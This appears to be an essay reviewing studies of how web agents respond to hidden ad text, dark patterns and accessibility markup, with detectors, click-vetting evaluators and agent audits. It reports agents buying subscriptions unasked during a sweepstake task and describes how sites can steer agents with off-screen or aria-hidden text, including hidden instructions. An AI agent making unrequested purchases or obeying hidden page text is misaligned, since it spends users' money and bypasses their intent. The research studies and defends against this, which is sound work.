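In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) tested how a site can get agents to notice its advertisements. They copied the website of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, an Austrian newspaper, and filled it with banners, videos, cookie dialogs and subscription offers. All the models they tested are now old. GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash (both early 2025) each did ten tasks ten times in Browser Use, for 300 runs in all, followed by further tests. In June 2025 the researchers also tried OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from screenshots.

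When asked to subscribe, the agents used the "Order Now" strip at the bottom of the screen or the "Subscribe" link at the top. They never clicked the side banners, which were linked images. The researchers then removed the strip and changed the banners in several ways. The table shows in how many of ten runs each model clicked a banner. The last column is inferred from how browsers build the accessibility tree, since the researchers tested no screen readers.

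| Change to the banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Would a screen reader speak it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order Now" drawn in the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A real button laid over the picture | 7 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| A description placed off the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| A description in ARIA attributes only | 0 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| A hidden description marked `aria-hidden` | 0 | 3 | 10 | No |
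| A description in an invented attribute, `data-llm-description` | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Off-screen text, invisible to sighted visitors, drew nearly every click away from a visible "Subscribe" link. The abstract reports that agents clicked banners only when there was a button overlay or an off-screen label, but Gemini also clicked in all ten runs, and GPT-4o in four, when the description was only in ARIA attributes. Operator never clicked a side banner in the tests with drawn or real buttons, and the researchers didn't test it with the hidden descriptions.

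The `aria-hidden` result matters most for targeted deception. Browser Use reads parsed HTML, so it passed on text that neither sighted visitors nor screen-reader users receive. A site owner could use the attribute to give such an agent a message that no person gets. Text that only agents read can also contain instructions to them, a risk the software developer Simon Willison raised when Atlas launched.

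None of these clicks shows that an agent was deceived. The user had asked for a subscription, the banner led to one, and the hidden text described the banner accurately. The experiment shows that hidden text can direct an agent's attention. A deceiver would need to do that, but honest advertisers want to do it too. To test deception, a researcher could add a false promise, such as "free for ever", to the off-screen description and leave the true price visible at checkout.

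A video test suggests that the false promise might work. A 12-second video showed a coupon code for two seconds, and the agents almost always missed it. When the researchers added a hidden text version, the agents in Browser Use took the information from the text and ignored the video, so they could not have noticed if the two had contradicted each other.

The agents also tended to stop at the first acceptable offer. At first, none found a combined digital and print subscription one screen further down. When the researchers asked for discount codes, Claude found it in eight runs out of ten, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. No agent reached a coupon placed ten screens down. The abstract gives the limit as two screens, although Claude scrolled as many as five times in one run. These agents evidently didn't see the whole page at once, so they could miss a fee notice low on the page, much as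 a screen-reader user who stops listening early could. A site owner who knew this could put the offer at the top and the conditions at the bottom.

### A sweepstake that required a subscription

In another task, Nitu and colleagues asked the agents to look for sweepstakes or contests and sign up for any they found. The site offered 20% off digital subscriptions, with a chance to win a trip for two to Jesolo, Italy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each bought a subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini bought one in seven. In its other three runs, Gemini didn't recognise the offer as a sweepstake.

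The researchers think the agents failed to weigh costs against benefits. But the instructions included a fictitious card number, because the models had refused to continue with payments without one. A user who says "sign up" and supplies a card has arguably given permission to pay. Still, most people entering a contest don't expect to buy a newspaper subscription, and the agents could have asked. Operator, which pauses for confirmation before purchases, refused the sweepstake task.

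When the same models met a paywall while summarising sports news, they used the headline or found a free article rather than buying a subscription. They seem to have spent money when a purchase looked like a condition of the task and no free alternative was available. The sweepstake offer was visible to everyone, so it wasn't targeted at agents. But a site owner who had read the paper could target agents by making a purchase look necessary for the tasks they usually come to do.

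In 30 runs, the agents never accepted a cookie dialog that claimed "97.3% of users choose full activation" and said its offer was about to expire. In 28 of 30 runs, they accepted a plain dialog that blocked the page. The exaggerated wording may have made the trick easier to detect. A false label like "Continue" has no such wording, so the agents' resistance to crude pressure is weak evidence of how well they would resist targeted deception.

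The models also had different weaknesses. In runs that ended in a subscription, Gemini chose the most expensive digital plan 20 of 27 times, while Claude chose the cheapest 24 of 30 times. Gemini always responded to ARIA descriptions alone, while Claude never did. A page tuned for one model may not work on another, and a seller might have to tune it again after each new release.

### Marketing copy in place of labels

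Nitu and colleagues advise advertisers to use real buttons, put important advertisements at the top left, describe them in hidden text, avoid video, and replace the browser's pop-up dialogs with ordinary HTML. They say this would make advertisements readable by machines "without harming user experience". But they did no tests with people, and a screen reader would speak their most effective hidden text aloud.

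Roselli had this kind of harm in mind when he objected to OpenAI's advice. He predicts that marketers will stuff keywords into any ARIA attribute that accepts human words, and he expects to see `aria-roledescription="FREE no-cost free cheap free mouthwash lids"` one day. That attribute changes how a screen reader announces an element's type, so a listener would hear the sales copy instead of the word "button". He also expects developers to add redundant or wrong roles.

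Even accurate marketing copy would take up a blind customer's time. If a shop added 12 words to the name of each of 40 links, someone listening at 300 words a minute would need another 96 seconds to hear them. A sighted customer would see no change. The extra words would also make a disclosure such as "Ad" harder to pick out.

Most of Roselli's piece, which he calls his "reactive thoughts", is a forecast, but the history of alt text makes it a reasonable one. HTML5 Accessibility, a site about accessible markup, also calls the advice to use ARIA disturbing, and recommends building with semantic HTML first. An ordinary HTML button normally takes its name from the words on it, so its spoken and visible labels are less likely to differ. The banner tests give the recommendation some support, since Claude and GPT-4o responded more often to a real button than to ARIA descriptions, but Gemini did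 the reverse.

### Which labels a shop has a reason to fix

The reply to Roselli is that commercial interest may finally get labels fixed. WebAIM thinks barriers persist partly because organisations find it easy to overlook their effect on disabled people. A shop is less likely to overlook a checkout button that agents can't find. Chrome for Developers notes that a missing label can stop both agents and people with visual disabilities from completing a task. In the banner tests, a real button got 19 clicks in 30 runs, while a picture of a button got none. A blind customer could use the real button too.

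This argument is strongest for the controls that make a sale. A shop earns more if agents can find "Add to basket", but it gains nothing when they find "Cancel membership" or "No thanks", and it may lose money when they recognise an advertisement. A shop guided only by commercial interest might label its order form perfectly and leave the cancellation page as it was. Google's audit would give it some reason to label the cancel button too, because the audit checks for a name on every interactive element. The audit wouldn't help with the "Ad" label on the lamp shop's light bulbs, because that label is a background image and not a control.

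Roselli and his opponents could both be right, since a shop can add names to its unlabelled buttons and fill those names with sales copy. If the commercial argument is working, WebAIM's next scan should find fewer unlabelled buttons and form fields. To find out whether blind customers are better off, someone would also have to compare the new names with the words on the screen, measure how long a screen reader takes to read them aloud, and check the buttons for refusing and cancelling as well as those for buying.

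## What users' defences and accessibility rules offer agents

Until shops fix their buttons for refusing and cancelling, customers have to protect themselves. The people Lewis and colleagues interviewed described several ways to do this, and the table compares each with the nearest thing a web agent could do.

| Defence | Cost to the person | Agent's counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
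| Double-checking before paying | Time and attention on every purchase | Reading the page again after each action | An agent doesn't tire of checking, but it may never start |
| Guessing from convention | Uncertainty and repeated attempts | Guessing from what similar pages do | A person knows she has guessed; an agent may report the guess as fact |
| Switching screen readers | Learning two or three programs | A second input, such as a screenshot | A screenshot is a more independent check than a second screen reader |
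| Getting sighted help | Fees, privacy and independence | Asking the user | A sighted helper looks at the page; the user may know only what the agent reports |
| Using an ad blocker | Difficult setup, broken pages | Filtering the page before the model reads it | A developer can do the setup once for everyone |
| Giving up | The purchase, or a subscription that continues | Stopping | People stop when they are fed up; agents tend to press on |

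Double-checking can be laborious. When one blind woman has trouble unticking a box, she moves the JAWS mouse pointer to the spot she is reading, makes sure it is in the right place and presses the key that stands in for the left mouse button. An agent can check more easily. Before paying for the lamp, it could compare the total with the $40 it expected, and a total of $46.99 would reveal the insurance even if every label on the page were wrong. The comparison is harder when the shop adds tax and delivery at the end, and it doesn't catch a free trial that charges the card next month.

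Guessing is safest where the page shows an error if the guess is wrong. One man's screen reader didn't announce which date format a form expected, so he tried different ones. A form usually rejects a date in the wrong format, but it accepts an order with unwanted insurance. Another man tried to imagine what he would have done as the developer, and likened the uncertainty to "playing the lottery". An agent would need instructions to record its guesses and tell the user about them.

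The second man also switched between screen readers, though he doubted that the average person would install and learn two or three. Switching can help, since JAWS read out cookie notices that NVDA missed, but both would read the dishonest shop's false label as "Continue". A screenshot would show an agent the visible words, "Continue with insurance", but the agent might not use them. Claude often fell for disguised advertisements in SusBench even with both inputs. A developer could make the agent compare each button's accessible name with its visible words and stop if they differ.

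Seven of the 16 participants had used visual interpreting services such as Aira, which provide help from a sighted person. One woman pays for 30 minutes a month and chooses carefully when to use them. One man wouldn't share his payment details even with a service he trusts. Another woman handed her phone to her husband to close an ad that had interrupted her Wordle game.

Sighted help works because the helper can see what the screen reader left out. If insurance has been added to the basket and an agent asks only "Shall I press Continue?", the user won't learn about the insurance and will probably agree. "The basket contains insurance for $6.99 that you didn't request" is a much better message, but the agent can write it only if it has noticed the insurance. Asking the user therefore helps only with decisions the agent has recognised.

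Three of the participants tried ad blockers and gave them up, one because they removed content she cared about. Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed 18 people, five of whom had got stuck on sites where the request to turn off the blocker didn't work with a screen reader. The few who often used a blocker were all expert users.

People in that study also said they close the browser when they realise they have followed an advertisement by mistake. Four then check for downloaded files and delete them. Agents could do something similar after visiting a suspicious page by listing what has changed, such as downloads, basket items and charges, because stopping does not undo those changes.

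Lewis and colleagues relate these choices to consequence-based accessibility, a framework in which people decide whether something is accessible enough by considering what could go wrong. The woman with 30 minutes of help a month has to ration it this way. Her rationing may be more useful to agents than any single defence. An agent that asked about every click would save its user no work, so it should ask only when a mistake would cost money or be hard to reverse.

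### What accessibility rules can forbid

Accessibility rules could spare people some of this work. Pellkvist and colleagues examined whether the rules might also help counter dark patterns. They used heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators inspect designs against a list of principles, and compared dark patterns with WCAG and related laws, including the European Accessibility Act. They found that the guidelines apply to three patterns: countdown timers, auto-play and hidden information.

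WCAG requires sites to let users turn off, adjust or extend most time limits, and to provide a way to stop sound that plays by itself for more than three seconds. Whether hidden information breaks a rule depends on how it is hidden. For example, a fee that appears only in a picture without alt text would break the rule on text alternatives, but a fee in plain text on a later page might break no rule. One man in the study by Lewis and colleagues said that not providing enough time is against WCAG and that a disabled person could sue over it.

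Even where a rule applies, it may remove the barrier but not the deception. If the lamp shop's clock set a real limit, the shop could satisfy WCAG by adding a button for more time, but it would still be hurrying its customers. The clock actually restarts when it reaches zero, so it arguably sets no limit, and the rule may not cover it.

A page could follow every WCAG guideline and still manipulate people, because WCAG concerns whether they can perceive, understand and operate the page, not whether its claims are true or its defaults suit them. Suppose the lamp shop labels the insurance box correctly, gives the "No thanks" link strong contrast and puts "Ad" in the name of the light-bulb link. The box would still be ticked in advance and the clock would still be false. The shop could also change "No thanks" to "No thanks, I like paying full price". The app in *Revealed or Reinforced* burdened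 its users even though its controls had labels.

Correct labels narrow the range of tricks to those that work even on readers, sighted or not, who have all the information.

### A detector for disguised advertisements

Companies that disguise advertisements have little reason to follow accessibility guidelines, so Kodandaram and colleagues built a program to find these advertisements. It searches the DOM for seven kinds of element that commonly hold deceptive advertisements. A classifier then classifies each candidate using its text and images, along with clues such as how closely the text resembles a summary of the page, whether the link is secure and whether the element has ARIA attributes. The researchers annotated advertisements on 500 web pages, took 1,200 examples, half of them deceptive, and kept a fifth for testing.

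The program's F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged advertisements that are deceptive, and recall, the share of deceptive advertisements that the program flags. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Flagging everything in the test set would give a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The program had a precision of 0.865 and a recall of 0.862, for an F1 of 0.86. With 120 advertisements of each kind, it would have caught about 103 of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged about 16 of the others.

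On 20 other web pages, the program's F1 was 0.88. These pages had about 40 deceptive advertisements in all, an average of two each, so a few different decisions would noticeably change the score. The published pseudocode returns only the highest-scoring candidate on a page. That would limit recall to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67 on these pages, so the program must have worked differently in the test.

One advertisement the program missed appeared among search results and had a "View Deal" button. The researchers think this may have happened because the advertisement had an ARIA attribute and its link didn't redirect several times. Most of the deceptive advertisements they had examined lacked ARIA, so the program probably learned to associate ARIA with honest advertisements. If an advertiser added ARIA to attract agents, the program would then be less likely to flag the advertisement as deceptive, regardless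 of what the labels contained.

### Having a language model rewrite the page

In *Leveraging Digital Accessibility Using Generative AI*, Schäfer, Sahabi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the HTML of a design with the prompt "Make that less manipulative", without a detection step, then repeated the request on the result. They produced 2,600 redesigns from 26 designs and analysed them by hand.

GPT-4o sometimes added a new deception, such as making one of several buttons look greyed out, and it also invented facts and options. A longer prompt with rules, such as not changing any numbers, greatly reduced the inventions. Both prompts worked best after three rounds. By then, the longer one had made 91% of the deceptive elements less manipulative than in the original designs.

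A less manipulative element can still manipulate, and the researchers did not test whether people or agents made better choices on the new pages. Their tests on real websites were only preliminary. An invented option could do harm at a checkout. If the model added a "Remove insurance" button with no working code behind it, a customer or an agent might press it and believe the insurance was gone. One page's HTML also doesn't show whether only three lamps are really left, so the model might delete a true warning. A dishonest shop could hide instructions to the model in the page, as attackers have done with agents.

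### Vetting an agent's clicks

Zhang and colleagues leave the page unchanged and check what the agent is about to do. A second model, the evaluator, receives a screenshot, the task and the coordinates of the proposed click, and judges whether the click is legitimate, ineffective or deceptive. The click goes through only if it is judged legitimate. Otherwise, the agent has to try something else.

Training penalised the evaluator ten times as heavily for approving a deceptive click as for rejecting a legitimate one. When the researchers removed this weighting, the evaluator's rate of approving deceptive clicks rose from about 10% to 28%. They also had another model turn the evaluator's mistakes into written advice, which the evaluator then received with each decision.

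| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks in which it was deceived |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS alone | 43.5% | 23.5% |
| UI-TARS with a small evaluator | 35.5% | 0% |
| UI-TARS with a larger evaluator | 58% | 1.5% |
| A closed-source model | 54.1% | 25% |
| The same model with the written advice | 62.5% | 19.4% |

The small evaluator prevented every deception but made the agent finish fewer tasks. The larger one did much better, partly because it also rejected clicks that would have done nothing. Written advice alone protected the closed-source model only modestly. The abstract reports a 53.8% reduction in susceptibility, which doesn't match any of these comparisons.

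All the tests used static screenshots, so the evaluator's performance on live websites is unknown. It would also miss insurance added by a pre-ticked box, because an agent that leaves the box ticked never clicks on it, and the later click on "Pay" looks legitimate. To catch this, the evaluator would have to check the contents of the basket as well as the click. An agent that reads the accessibility tree could still benefit, because the evaluator would receive the visible words on a mislabelled button.

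### Agents as auditors

An agent could also look for dark patterns on behalf of other visitors. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tried this on the websites of 456 data brokers registered in California, where people have a legal right to see the data such companies hold on them. Their agent, GPT-5 in Browser Use, followed the steps for requesting this data but did not submit the request. It reported which of eight dark patterns it had met, with its evidence.

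On 100 of the sites, the researchers compared the agent's reports with human judgments. Given only the task and definitions, the agent was right about 70.8% of the time. Telling it to act as an auditor made it find more patterns but raise more false alarms. With examples and step-by-step reasoning added, accuracy reached 86.7%, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 74.4%. But the researchers based the examples partly on the same 100 sites, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar ones. The human judgments were also uncertain. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.52 between two annotators at first and rose to 0.74 after they discussed their disagreements.

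The agent found 91% of the cases in which a site added unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of those in which a site hid information. The hidden information was often behind disguised links or in sections that the agent had to expand. An agent with this weakness can confirm many problems, but its failure to find any is poor evidence that a site is honest.

The accuracy figures also exclude sites where the agent didn't finish. It completed the process on 87% of the first 100 sites and 79% of the rest. CAPTCHAs and other barriers against bots caused 25.8% of the failures. In another 10.1%, the agent couldn't find where to make a request. Sun and colleagues counted these as technical failures but acknowledge that some could reflect dark patterns, so the audit may have missed some of the worst sites.

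Sun and colleagues say their results measure interface design and do not establish that any design is illegal. This may make the results less useful to enforcers, judging by the title of a 2026 study of how regulatory practitioners view automated detection, *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*.

### Remedies for both readers

Adding missing information to the accessibility tree would help both screen-reader users and agents that read the tree. Kodandaram and colleagues suggest inserting text descriptions of the deceptive advertisements that their program finds. If the word "Advertisement" became part of the link's accessible name, screen-reader users who jump between links would hear it and an agent would receive it. They also suggest links for skipping an advertisement, which would save screen-reader users time but do little for an agent that receives the whole page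 at once.

Software could also generate missing labels. Schäfer and colleagues surveyed 19 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 13 about AI in screen readers. Participants wanted descriptions of unlabelled images, short page summaries and help completing actions, but they stressed that AI should extend existing assistive technology, not replace it. Agents could use the generated labels too, but a wrong label could mislead both agents and screen-reader users, so the software should mark the labels it has generated.

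Having a model rewrite a page would only partly help screen-reader users and agents. Everyone benefits if the model unticks the insurance box. Making two buttons the same size helps sighted people, magnifier users and agents that receive screenshots, but screen-reader users hear no difference. Blind users would also have trouble checking what the model had removed, which makes the consent questions Schäfer and colleagues raise more serious for them.

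An evaluator that checks each click against a stated task mainly suits agents, because a blind customer browsing for a lamp hasn't written her task down. She could use a simpler version that reads out any extras before she pays.

More accessible CAPTCHAs would help blind people but not AI agents. Lewis and colleagues cite a survey by Gaggi and colleagues, which found reCAPTCHA v3 more accessible than v2 for people with visual impairments. But v3 is still meant to keep out automated visitors, including agents that audit sites for blind people's benefit.

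Audits could help both screen-reader users and AI agents if they led sites to change, but auditors have to examine what each group receives. Sun and colleagues used an agent that worked from page code and screenshots, so it might not detect that a screen reader reads a notice too late. Tools such as *InterA11y* (2026), in which AI agents look for accessibility errors, could find some of the problems that such an audit misses.

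Changing the offer itself would help the most people. Metz recommends safe defaults, clear prices and easy cancellation. If the lamp shop left the insurance box unticked, a customer or agent that skipped it would pay $40. The shop would lose some insurance sales, though, so it may not make the change unless a regulator requires it.
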